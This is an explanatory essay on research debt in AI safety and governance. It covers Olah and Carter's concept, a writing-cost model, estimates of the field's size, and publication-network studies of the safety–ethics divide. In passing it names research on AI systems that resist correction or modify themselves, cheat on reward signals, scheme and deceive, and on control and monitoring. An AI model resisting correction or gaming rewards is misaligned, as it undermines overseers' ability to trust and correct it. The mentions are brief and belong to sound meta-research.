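# Research debt in AI safety and governance: causes, costs and remedies

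## What research debt is, and the field it is applied to

Research debt is the explaining, ordering and clarifying that a research field leaves undone as its results pile up. The machine-learning researchers Chris Olah and Shan Carter described the idea in *Research Debt* (2017), a short essay in the online journal Distill. Newcomers to a subject such as mathematics expect to study hard for years before they can contribute anything. Olah and Carter argue that much of this difficulty is avoidable, and persists because nobody has written the tutorials, reviews and textbooks that would remove it, though many newcomers take it as a measure of the field's progress. The term has since spread on the web forums where people working on AI safety and governance discuss their research.

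The definition uses what Olah and Carter call interpretive labour, the effort it takes to get an idea understood. The person explaining can do most of that work or leave it to the readers. Research debt is the missing interpretive labour, added up over a whole field. Since a paper has a few authors and may have thousands of readers, saving an hour in writing it can add far more than an hour to the total time spent reading it. The term also covers ideas that nobody has thought through properly, at least in public. Some researchers have a much better version of an idea than the one they published, and everyone else has to work from the published one.

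Olah and Carter list four forms of research debt. The first is poor exposition, where an idea is sound but nobody has explained it well. For example, a paper may prove an important theorem without a worked example, so each reader has to construct one. The second is undigested ideas, which are still rough and become far easier to understand once someone finds the right analogies and language. *The benefits of distillation in research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the analogies for curved spacetime that now let a 13-year-old follow the intuitive part of the theory. The third is bad abstractions and notation, which are early conventions that a field cannot get rid of. Physicists still call an object with extra electrons negative, and every student has to get used to it. The fourth is noise, which means there are too many papers and no easy way to filter them. Readers who want one sentence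 on what a paper found often have to work through the paper to get it. Olah and Carter think noise is the form that experts feel most.

These forms of research debt require different people to fix them. One good writer can repair poor exposition, but a better notation helps only if the rest of the field adopts it. No author can remove noise by writing more clearly, because noise is not a fault of any single paper.

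The word "debt" comes by way of software, where programmers speak of technical debt when a team writes code in a way that is quick now but causes trouble later. If a developer copies the same block into five files to meet a deadline, whoever changes it afterwards has to change it five times. Research debt also builds up easily and is hard to clear. The comparison is weaker when it comes to who does the extra work. A software team often has to maintain its own shortcuts, but researchers who write an unclear paper already understand it, so the extra work falls to readers they may never meet. Those readers may not notice it either, because they are used to mediocre explanations and assume that nothing better is possible.

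Some research debt also comes from a field being young. Olah and Carter compare new ideas to early engineering prototypes, which are naturally rough, and object only when researchers publish the prototype and move on. AI safety is a young field, so its literature would be somewhat messy even if its researchers were unusually good at explaining their work.

### Three remedies that people run together

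Distillation here means reworking existing research to make it easier to understand. (Machine-learning engineers also use the word for training a small model on the outputs of a larger one.) Olah and Carter call distillation the opposite of research debt. They argue that a good explanation often transforms the idea, and that producing one can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery.

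A literature review gathers, organises and assesses the research on a question. It shows which findings agree, which rest on weak evidence and where the gaps are. A reader can learn from a good review that eleven papers support a claim and three do not, and still be unable to follow any of their methods.

A syllabus is a chosen and ordered set of readings or exercises, with or without a taught course. It shows learners what to read and, by omission, what to skip, but it does not make unclear readings clearer.

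People who write about research debt tend to blur the differences between distillations, reviews and syllabuses. Olah and Carter put tutorials, reviews and textbooks in one list of things that would make a field easier to learn. *The benefits of distillation in research* uses the AGI Safety Fundamentals course as an example of distillation. The course replaced scattered blog posts and papers with a fixed sequence that participants discuss in groups, which makes it a syllabus, though it may contain distillations. Each remedy addresses a different part of the problem, so evidence that a course helps its students is not evidence that literature reviews help policymakers. Distillation addresses poor exposition, undigested ideas and bad notation. Reviews mostly address noise, and so do syllabuses, but for beginners, who cannot yet tell which papers matter.

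### The field

The scope of AI safety is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the simplest definition, work that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk. Many of them mean something narrower, centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic outcomes.

Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended and to find out when they don't. The larger branches of this work include interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour by its inner workings), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Governance research covers laws, standards, company policies and international agreements, along with forecasts of what these will need to address. Together, the two areas draw on machine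 learning, computer security, philosophy, law, economics, political science and safety engineering. The field adopted the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, from safety engineering.

Someone trained in one of these disciplines will be a beginner in most of the others. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study with experts in AI safety and AI ethics, attributes the barrier between research communities more to limited access to knowledge and people than to disagreement about what matters. One participant described having trouble finding any way to access expertise on human-centred AI. The vocabulary is also unsettled. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), which looks at these communities from a social work perspective, notes that the name for the general concern has changed from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety, and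 takes this as a sign that the communities have not yet consolidated as disciplines.

The literature is scattered across at least four kinds of place, of which academic conferences have been counted most thoroughly. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 main-track papers at ten conferences in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers, and 97.1% of them appeared at the machine-learning and language-processing venues. The study's narrow definition of safety excludes general robustness work, so a broader one would produce a higher count. Even so, 1,282 papers in a year is more than anyone can read carefully, which makes the volume an example of what Olah and Carter call noise.

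A good deal of the work on AI safety and governance appears outside these conferences. In the same count, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years were mainly about control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to), scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, which are among the field's most prominent public concerns. Another 21 fell under policy and governance, although the classifiers put a further 183 papers on governance and law into the separate class of AI ethics.

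Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before or instead of peer review, hold much of the rest. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases for alignment by government institutes, non-profits and AI companies. It reports that none of the work it cites had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the people involved work to short timescales. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, describes researchers who regard even a three-month conference cycle as too slow.

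The field also uses web forums, chiefly LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues treat these forums as part of how the community forms and produces its knowledge, along with career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. An argument on a forum may be spread across a post, its comments and several replies posted months apart, and a newcomer who wants to know how it ended has to read them all.

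The last group is company websites and papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and, after adjusting for authorship, credited 438 to academic institutions and 255 to AI companies. The companies gave policy and governance consistently low priority. They also withhold some results, so distillations and reviews cannot cover them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that a large internal review apparatus of policy, communications and legal staff affected which projects people were willing to start.

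Because of this scatter, no single index covers the field, and researchers who study it have to choose what to leave out. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, excludes preprints and the two forums, which it describes as central platforms for parts of the community. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), by contrast, added work from 35 named labs and a number of individual authors to its collection of safety papers. Two studies of "the AI safety literature" can therefore cover rather different sets of work.

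### How many people, and how many of them are new

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the usual estimate of the field's size, which is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work, including governance, policy and advocacy. McAleese listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at each one's staff numbers.

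The count covers only people at listed organisations, so it misses university researchers who work on safety outside those groups, and staff at AI companies who spend only part of their time on it. It includes 30 technical staff at Google DeepMind, but one reader of the post thought the true number was above 40. The count may also be too high in places, because some of the non-technical organisations listed, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, work on much more than safety in the narrow sense.

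Other estimates are compatible with McAleese's or higher. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, it estimates that "only a few thousand people" work on the most important challenges from AI. The higher figure may reflect a wider definition as much as a larger headcount.

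The field's growth is harder to estimate than its size, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list left out. McAleese estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022, so comparing the two totals directly would suggest that the field almost tripled in three years and its non-technical side grew fivefold. In the 2025 tables, organisations founded by 2022 have 386 technical and 294 non-technical staff, 680 in all. If those figures are used as the 2022 baseline, the field grew by about 60% and its non-technical side by about 70%.

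The estimate of 680 is probably too high because the newer model assumes that each organisation has always had its present staff. An institute that began with two people and now has forty counts as forty from its first year. McAleese conceded this when readers objected to his figures for earlier years. The older estimate of 400 is probably too low because it omits some organisations. If the true figure lies between the two, net growth since 2022 accounts for between 38% and 64% of the people in the field in 2025. The share of newcomers would be higher, since some of those present in 2022 have left and been replaced. Even at the lower end of the range, a large minority of the field has had three years or less to learn the literature.

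### What the evidence has to show

The case for worrying about research debt in AI safety and governance rests on three claims: debt slows newcomers, it causes duplicated work, and distillations, reviews and syllabuses reduce it. Olah and Carter assert versions of all three based on experience and a simple model of the effort needed to explain and understand ideas, but they offer no data.

Each claim has a rival explanation. Newcomers may be slow because the subject is hard. Duplication may have a cause other than bad explanations. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing complained that trainees in mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods, and blamed this on the trainees' failure to engage with mainstream academic venues. If that is right, the earlier papers could have been clear and still gone unread. Some duplication is also useful,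 since a result that two groups reach independently is more trustworthy. As for the remedies, an explanation can help everyone who reads it without visibly changing the field if the people who most need it don't read it.

Research debt is the gap between the effort readers now spend on an idea and the effort they would spend if a good explanation existed. Nobody can measure it directly, because the effort a good explanation would require is a guess until someone writes one, and even then a better one may be possible. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, each of which can change for reasons unrelated to debt.

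| Proxy | Claim it bears on | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Few joint papers between research communities | Duplicated work | Different goals, funders or employers |
| Rediscovery (publishing an existing method or finding without knowing or citing the earlier work) and renaming (a new term for an old concept) | Duplicated work | Haste, or separate venues and reading habits |
| Many competing definitions and lists of risks | Duplicated work | Real disagreement, or different purposes |
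| Newcomers' reports of difficulty | Slower newcomers | The subject is hard |
| Careers of people who took a course | Effect of syllabuses | Self-selection: those who apply and get in already differ from those who do not |
| Comprehension or reading time, with and without an explanation | Slower newcomers; effect of distillations | Chance differences between groups, or an unusually easy text |

The comparison in the last row comes closest to measuring research debt directly, because an experimenter can hold the idea constant and vary only the explanation. But each experiment covers one text and one group of readers, usually for about an hour, while claims about research debt concern a whole literature and the years people spend learning it.

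## Why explanations go missing: a cost model and researchers' accounts

In a margin note to *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter put their argument about effort into a formula. Imagine a group of N researchers who all want to understand each other's work. Each of them spends *a* hours explaining their own idea and *b* hours understanding each colleague's, so the cost per person is roughly

*a* + *bN*

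(Strictly, each person has N − 1 colleagues, but the difference hardly matters in a large group.) Writers can usually lower *b* by raising *a*, which matters more in a larger group because *b* is multiplied by N.

An example with invented numbers shows when the extra writing saves time overall. Suppose a quick write-up takes 10 hours to write and each reader needs 2 hours to understand it, while a careful one takes 30 hours to write and each reader needs 1.

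| Group size | Hours per person, quick writing (10 + 2N) | Hours per person, careful writing (30 + N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 210 | 130 |

If careful writing takes 20 extra hours and saves each reader one hour, it saves time overall once it has more than 20 readers. With 100 readers, the net saving is 80 hours.

But few researchers read everything their colleagues write. If only a tenth of the group reads each work, the group needs more than 200 members for careful writing to be worth the effort. If only 1% reads each work, it needs more than 2,000. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has only about 1,100 full-time equivalents, though one reader thought this was probably a significant undercount.

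The headcount is only a rough guide, because people outside the field and people who join later also read its work. Explaining a piece of writing carefully is worth the extra writing time if at least 20 people will read it. A paper that reaches 1% of 1,100 people has 11 readers, so explaining it carefully wastes 9 hours overall. A tutorial with 500 readers saves 480 hours after subtracting the extra writing time. The model therefore supports carefully explaining widely used ideas much more strongly than carefully explaining everything.

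Olah and Carter also use the formula to explain why fields split up. Suppose each researcher can spare 500 hours a year for explaining their own work and understanding other people's. If they all write quickly, each can keep up with 245 colleagues, and if they all write carefully, 470. In a larger field, they have to specialise and ignore some of their colleagues. Specialisation then makes the problem worse, because each work reaches a smaller share of the field and careful writing is less often worth the extra time. Specialists who write only for each other have little reason to make their work readable to anyone else.

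### Who pays and who benefits

Researchers may explain too little even when explaining more would save the group time. In the group of 100, someone who writes carefully while everyone else writes quickly spends 230 hours instead of 210 and saves each of the 99 colleagues an hour. If everyone writes carefully, each person spends 130 hours, but anyone who goes back to quick writing spends only 110. Quick writing saves the writer 20 hours whatever the others do, so the group can easily end up at 210 hours each when 130 was possible.

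Economists call this a public good problem. A commenter discussing *Publish or perish* (2023), an AI Alignment Forum post by the AI professor David Krueger, applied the same reasoning to academic publication. Most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so a researcher can be right that it isn't worth their time even if the field loses out.

Writers also benefit from the extra 20 hours. Olah and Carter say that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could, so the writing may improve their own thinking. A clear paper may also attract more citations. But in Olah and Carter's experience, most good researchers don't find it worthwhile to take energy away from pursuing results. Olah and Carter doubt that more cynical explanations, such as wanting work to look difficult or wanting to slow down competitors, are the main cause, but acknowledge that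 they might not be cynical enough.

Someone else could write the explanation, but Olah and Carter say that many people who would like to do this work lack a career path, places to learn and role models, because other researchers don't count it as a real contribution. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has since called for more distillers, and Distill, the journal meant to support them, has closed. A field can also hand over only some of the work. One textbook author cannot polish every idea from scratch, and explaining research well requires a deep understanding of it, so the best candidates are often researchers whose time is already scarce.

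### Explanations that go out of date

The 20 readers can arrive over time. If a piece gets two readers a month, careful writing starts to save time overall after ten months. But if a newer result replaces it after six months, it will have had only 12 readers, and the extra effort will have taken more time than it saved.

This matters in AI safety because many experiments concern particular AI models, which companies soon replace. If a result stays useful for six months, the three-month conference cycle criticised in Transformer takes up half of that time.

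Methods and concepts tend to last longer than measurements of a single model, so they are better candidates for careful explanation. Some research debt also disappears on its own, because people stop using a result and no longer need a better explanation of it.

### The burden of knowledge

Newcomers may also take a long time because there is more to learn. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that inventors have to learn what others have found before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, each generation must either study for longer or master a narrower area, and people with narrower expertise have to work in teams.

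Jones tested the idea on US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, he calculated the probability that an inventor who worked alone changed technological field between one patent and the next. It fell by about 6% per decade.

The age data should be read with some caution. Patents don't record dates of birth, so Jones matched names and postcodes against a public website and found a unique match for 56,281 of 224,152 inventors. He warns that these were not a random sample, although the trends in team size and specialisation also appeared among them.

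Jones also compared fields. He estimated how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields with more knowledge behind their patents, teams were larger and solo inventors changed field less often. But the average age at first invention varied little between fields, and was about 29 in 31 of 36 technological categories.

In Jones's model, this results from career choice. Fewer people enter a field that is hard to learn, so those who do face less competition, and incomes even out across fields. Inventors therefore choose about the same amount of education in every field, and where there is more to learn, that education covers a smaller part of the subject.

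If AI safety researchers behave the same way, the time newcomers take to produce their first work could be a poor measure of research debt. Newcomers to a field with a lot of debt might produce their first work on time but know only a small part of the field.

The burden of knowledge and research debt both make it harder to reach the frontier. The burden of knowledge is the amount someone has to learn, while research debt is the unnecessary effort involved in learning it. Jones's data cannot separate them, since badly explained knowledge would also delay inventors and push them to specialise. He suggests that better ways of passing on knowledge could offset its growth, which is close to Olah and Carter's argument for distillation.

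An online essay, *Against the burden of knowledge*, argues that knowledge doesn't always accumulate in this way. New theories can replace old ones, as when Copernicus's model of the solar system spared later astronomers from learning centuries of work on Ptolemy's. People can also use tools without learning what went into them, as a software entrepreneur can use a laptop without studying how chips are designed. The trends in age, team size and specialisation could also have a different cause, such as academic institutions that favour established researchers and cautious projects.

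A commenter on the essay replied that Ptolemy is an extreme example, because students still learn Newton's mechanics even though Einstein's theory superseded it. The commenter added that whoever proposes a new model has to master the old one to show why the new one is better. This is important for AI safety because the people working when the field abandons a research programme cannot skip it, though later newcomers may be able to.

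Jones's figures come from twentieth-century inventors, so they don't show how fast the burden is growing in AI safety. Many of the field's papers are only a few years old, and a newcomer's difficulty may come more from having to learn parts of several disciplines than from the age of the literature.

### What researchers say about their own reasons

In the cost model, people explain less when they expect few readers, when writing takes a lot of effort, or when the result will soon be out of date. Krueger heard versions of the first two reasons when he urged AI safety researchers outside academia to publish in machine-learning venues. They told him that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

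Transformer presents these as the reasons such researchers tend to give, but Krueger calls the post a "brief, stylized recounting of a few conversations". The post therefore shows that some people gave these reasons, but not that most would.

Expecting advanced AI soon adds to the time pressure. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) within two years might feel that the field needs to act and "can't be standing around writing". In the model, a short timeline makes the writer's hours more valuable now and leaves fewer years for readers to benefit.

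Close social ties make it easier to do without written explanations. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and their friends, partners and colleagues often work in the same field. Someone who doesn't understand a paper can ask its author at lunch. This works well for one person, but the author has to repeat the explanation for the next, and people elsewhere never hear it. Social ties also affect hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that he finds it much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet.

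A reader of Transformer's article thought it exaggerated how closed the field is. The reader said, without giving figures, that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, publish at main conferences, and that those who don't are mostly doing work academics find uninteresting. If this is right, the habits Krueger described in 2023 may be less typical of people entering the field now.

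Other causes apply inside AI companies. Hilton said he was fairly well insulated from commercial pressure at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, but expected this to be harder now. Transformer reports that around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish. The anonymous former OpenAI employee who described the company's large review apparatus said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and few were about its rigour or merit. This is one person's account of one company, and Transformer's article has no comparable account from a company with a lighter review process.

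For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how AI might go wrong and what the field should do. He chose interviews partly because he thought many ideas and opinions in AI safety exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. He started from this view, so the interviews don't independently confirm it. But he found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, and concluded that the field is more divided than an outsider might infer. One would expect this if part of the debate is never published.

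When McLean asked what mistakes the field had made, eight of the 17 said it was too insular. Two of the eight wanted more contact with academia, and another two complained about jargon, including "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe). One respondent, Noah Siegel, accepted that shorthand lets people exchange ideas faster but thought the field used too much of it. Jargon is a clear case of writers saving time for themselves and their closest readers while slowing newcomers down.

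The numbers don't show what share of the field holds each view. McLean did not raise every topic in every interview, so the nine people who didn't mention insularity may agree that it is a problem. He also chose respondents for their diversity, their seniority and how easily he could reach them. He had standard questions about the field's mistakes in general, but none about why respondents left their own work unexplained.

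Even a large random survey would have trouble showing whether the reasons people give for not publishing are the real ones. In his post, Krueger wondered whether avoiding publication protects researchers from competition, because outsiders then have to come to them to learn about the area. Commenters objected that anyone can read a forum post. One suggested more simply that publishing might not be worth the effort, or that researchers might exaggerate the effort because formatting papers and answering reviewers is boring. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of what researchers do, not accusing them of bad motives.

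A researcher in any of these situations could truthfully tell an interviewer that they were too busy, but the right remedy depends on which situation they are in. An editor could help people who don't know how to write papers, and one commenter suggested paying somebody to work full time converting the best forum posts into papers. Neither would help a researcher whose employer won't approve publication.

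### Work that researchers withhold on purpose

In the cost model, every additional reader is a benefit. Some safety researchers disagree, because an insight into how AI systems work may also help someone build a more powerful one. They worry that dangerous systems could then arrive sooner, before anyone knows how to make them safe. A clear explanation could therefore do more harm than an obscure one, because it would also save time for people building more powerful systems.

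The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, turned this concern into a general policy. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained its decision to share less of its research by default. Under the policy, quoted in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. OpenAI also predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's step was useful at least because it would generate data about the consequences.

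In the same update, MIRI argued that "deconfusion" is important, using the term to mean working out how to think clearly about topics that are still muddled. This resembles the digestion of ideas that Olah and Carter want, but it doesn't reduce other researchers' debt if the results stay inside one organisation.

Ajeya Cotra, one of McLean's respondents, thought that some researchers, such as those at MIRI, had been too secretive. McLean also reports an argument that secrecy is a sign of weak results, because the work has had little outside criticism and researchers with impressive findings would be more tempted to share them. However, an impressive finding may also be dangerous to release. McLean did not hear MIRI's answer because none of the staff he approached was available.

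Cotra defended greater understanding with an analogy of cars driving through fog towards piles of gold, with spikes on the ground and a cliff ahead. Clearing the fog lets the drivers go faster, but if they are already heading for the cliff, it is still better that they can see it. McLean had worried that improving the general understanding of AI would speed up its development, but the interviews persuaded him that better understanding was good on average. Some results may still be worth withholding. A compromise is to share them freely within a trusted group, which reduces repeated work among its members but does not help newcomers and outside researchers.

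### The case for speed

Some researchers accept that their work is hard for outsiders to read but think making it easier is not the best use of their time. One commenter on *Publish or perish*, who works full time on alignment and draws on neuroscience, argued that for some people and projects, getting results into a machine-learning conference could halve the time left for research and for communicating with other specialists. The loss could be greater if it changed what they chose to work on. He compared alignment researchers to climate modellers, who should spend most of their time improving their models with other climate modellers, in whatever technical language suits them, and leave the popular books to other people. In AI safety, he said, academics who already care about the subject can pass on the ideas, and interested outsiders can learn the jargon.

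The model can account for this argument by weighting people's time differently. If an hour of the writer's time is worth five of a typical reader's, careful writing needs 100 readers to be worthwhile instead of 20. The weight could be even larger for someone working on an urgent problem that few others can solve. But the same reasoning favours careful writing when the readers are senior researchers whose time is also scarce.

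Some of the strongest arguments for speed are arguments against peer review, which is a separate matter from clear explanation. Peer review is slow, and reviewers are unpaid. Transformer describes overworked academics handing their reviews to ChatGPT, to the point where ICML, a major machine-learning conference, condemned the practice on its ethics page. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts.

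Publication doesn't guarantee careful readers either. The commenter who drew on neuroscience said researchers had told him he might be the first person to read their peer-reviewed papers in detail, apart from close collaborators and referees. Another commenter on *Publish or perish*, who had moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong, thought other fields should copy the forums. Experts discuss journal articles in private, but they discuss posts in public, where the author and everyone else can learn from the criticism straight away.

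These points weaken Krueger's advice to publish in machine-learning venues, but they are a weaker excuse for unclear writing. Olah and Carter's complaint applies to peer-reviewed papers as much as to forum posts. A researcher who skips the conference could spend a few of the hours saved on a worked example and still have time left over.

In the same discussion, a commenter who writes for both journals and forums argued that many forum posts are much too unclear to be useful to outsiders, though fixing this would take little extra effort. He also warned that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly point out that someone has already done the work. In such cases, he thought, the speed gained by skipping review is partly an illusion. He recommended starting with preprints, which have many of the benefits of a paper without the wait for reviewers,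 though they attract less feedback. He had helped turn two pieces of informal research into preprints, and both needed substantial rewriting and expansion, which he considered worthwhile.

Short timelines don't always favour speed over explanation. Another participant in the discussion said the plan had always been to do the research first and communicate it to the world when the time was right, and he thought that moment had come because the field was running out of time. If other people have to use a result within two years, they also have to understand it by then, so they can't wait for a textbook.

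A researcher could publish quickly and write a careful explanation only once many people were using the idea. This would avoid spending 20 hours on a paper with 11 readers. But early readers would have only the rough version, and the author might have moved on to something else by the time the idea was widely used.

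## Publication data on how divided the field is

Olah and Carter's model of research debt predicts that a growing field will split into groups that mostly ignore each other's work. Publication records can help show whether this has happened in and around AI safety. Co-authorship shows who works with whom, and citations show which literatures draw on each other. The words in titles and abstracts show whether two groups write about the same subjects.

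Publication data don't show who has read or understood a paper. People cite some papers they have only skimmed and read others without ever citing them. Two researchers can also follow each other's work for years without writing anything together. The data can therefore reveal a gap between two groups, but not whether better explanations would close it.

### Who writes with whom

Most of the data concern how AI safety relates to AI ethics, a field that focuses on harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and the misuse of personal data. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 venues, covering 2020 to 2025. Four of the venues cover machine learning, five cover language processing and three specialise in ethics or safety.

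The researchers searched for papers using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and 11,831 papers matched at least one term. The lists caught most relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones, so the researchers had a language model check each title and abstract and reject papers that were mainly about something else. This screening left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. In a test of 120 decisions, the model agreed with one human annotator on 109 and with the other on 113.

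Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper pure safety if all its terms came from the safety list (2,874 papers), pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list (2,959), and mixed otherwise (609). They labelled authors the same way, using all of an author's papers, and then dropped everyone with only one paper. The remaining 4,564 authors make up the network, in which a link joins any two people who have written a paper together.

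Homophily, the share of co-authorship links between people of the same group, was 83.1%. If people in a network with the same proportions of safety and ethics researchers chose their co-authors at random, it would be about 51%. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the groups counts against each group's percentage but only once in the total.

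Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the two fields is fragile and relies on a handful of people who link them. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% accounted for 88.1%. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily among the rest to 90.7%.

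### How deep the divide is

Roytburg and Miller compared their results with two kinds of randomised network. In one, they shuffled the labels among the authors and left the links alone. In the other, they rewired the links but kept each author's number of links the same. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either.

The dependence on a few authors looks much less specific to the split between the fields. With shuffled labels, the top 1% still accounted for 52.9% of the chains, and the top 5% for 86.4%. Rewiring lowered these shares further, to 38.3% and 77.0%. The same well-connected people would hold the network together however one divided it in two, so losing them would cut researchers off from others in their own field as well as from those in the other field.

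The distances between authors don't show a clear division either. The table gives the share of author pairs linked by a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps.

| Maximum steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within three steps, pairs of researchers from different fields are the least connected. Within five steps, 16.9% of these cross-field pairs are connected, which is more than for pairs of ethics researchers but less than the 21.5% expected if field labels were shuffled. Within seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for same-field pairs is no longer statistically significant. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered rather than forming a tight camp of their own.

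The labels are a bigger problem. Roytburg and Miller count 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) as mixed, meaning they have used terms from both the safety and ethics lists. Yet the three homophily percentages fit together as they would in a network with only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each mixed author to one of the two. Every link between the groups must involve a mixed author, because if a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its terms would make at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who focus exclusively on safety or on ethics, which is too strong when half of the authors are mixed.

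Some of the homophily also results from how authors are labelled. Suppose five people write two papers together on jailbreaking (getting a model to break its rules) and nothing else. All ten links among them count as safety links, because the same papers determine both the links and the labels. Shuffling the labels removes this dependence, so the comparison with random networks can't correct for it. A fairer test would label authors by something other than their joint papers, such as their university department.

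Keyword errors could bias the result in either direction. The safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation", so a paper on biased hiring software could count as mixed because it mentions testing a fix. The ethics list includes "AI governance" and "AI regulation", so research on regulating catastrophic risks could count as ethics.

The network also omits preprints and forum posts. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly because they haven't been peer reviewed, and partly because many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice. Including forum posts might make the divide look deeper if few ethics researchers write there. Including citations might make it look shallower, since people can use the work of researchers they have never written with. Roytburg and Miller accept this, and describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation,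 which does not necessarily mean that ideas don't pass between the two groups.

Safety and ethics researchers probably co-author mostly within their own field, but 83.1% is not a reliable measure of how often they do. The claim that the two fields depend on a few researchers to connect them has little support once one accounts for the network's structure.

### What the two groups write about

Researchers who don't write papers together may still work on the same problems. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh examined this in two reviews of the content of papers.

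*AI Safety for Everyone* searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023. A paper qualified if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as training or deployment. The search found 2,666 papers, and following up 11 influential papers added another 117, including some preprints. Removing papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to a narrow use left 383.

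Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noisy data and unusual inputs. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that modify themselves or resist correction. It includes the papers that directly discuss existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe), but they make up only part of the group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore object to treating safety research as mainly about existential risk, and worry that this framing puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons.

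The search rules explain part of this finding. The search term "robust" brings in many general engineering papers, and the rules exclude the forums and most preprints, where people concerned about existential risk often publish. A paper can also be motivated by existential risk without discussing it, for example if its author sees cheating on simple reward signals as an early version of a more dangerous problem. The review shows that peer-reviewed work on safe AI is broad, but it doesn't measure how the people who call themselves the AI safety community divide their time.

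The second review, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers. The ethics papers are the full proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, so the safety papers are the 383 from the earlier review plus 1,397 from labs and individual researchers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn the title and abstract of each safety and ethics paper into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the two groups were in each year. The groups have become more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may be partly responsible, since these tools make everyone's prose more uniform.

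One of them also assigned every paper to up to three categories of risk and of remedy. Seven categories of risk appeared in both fields, including opaque models, poor benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance. The fields often approach these risks differently. Ethics researchers want explanations that help people challenge an automated decision or hold someone responsible for it, while safety researchers want to understand a model well enough to prevent failures. Some methods are mostly confined to one field. Safety papers almost never involve the people affected by a system in designing it, and the ethics papers don't study how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

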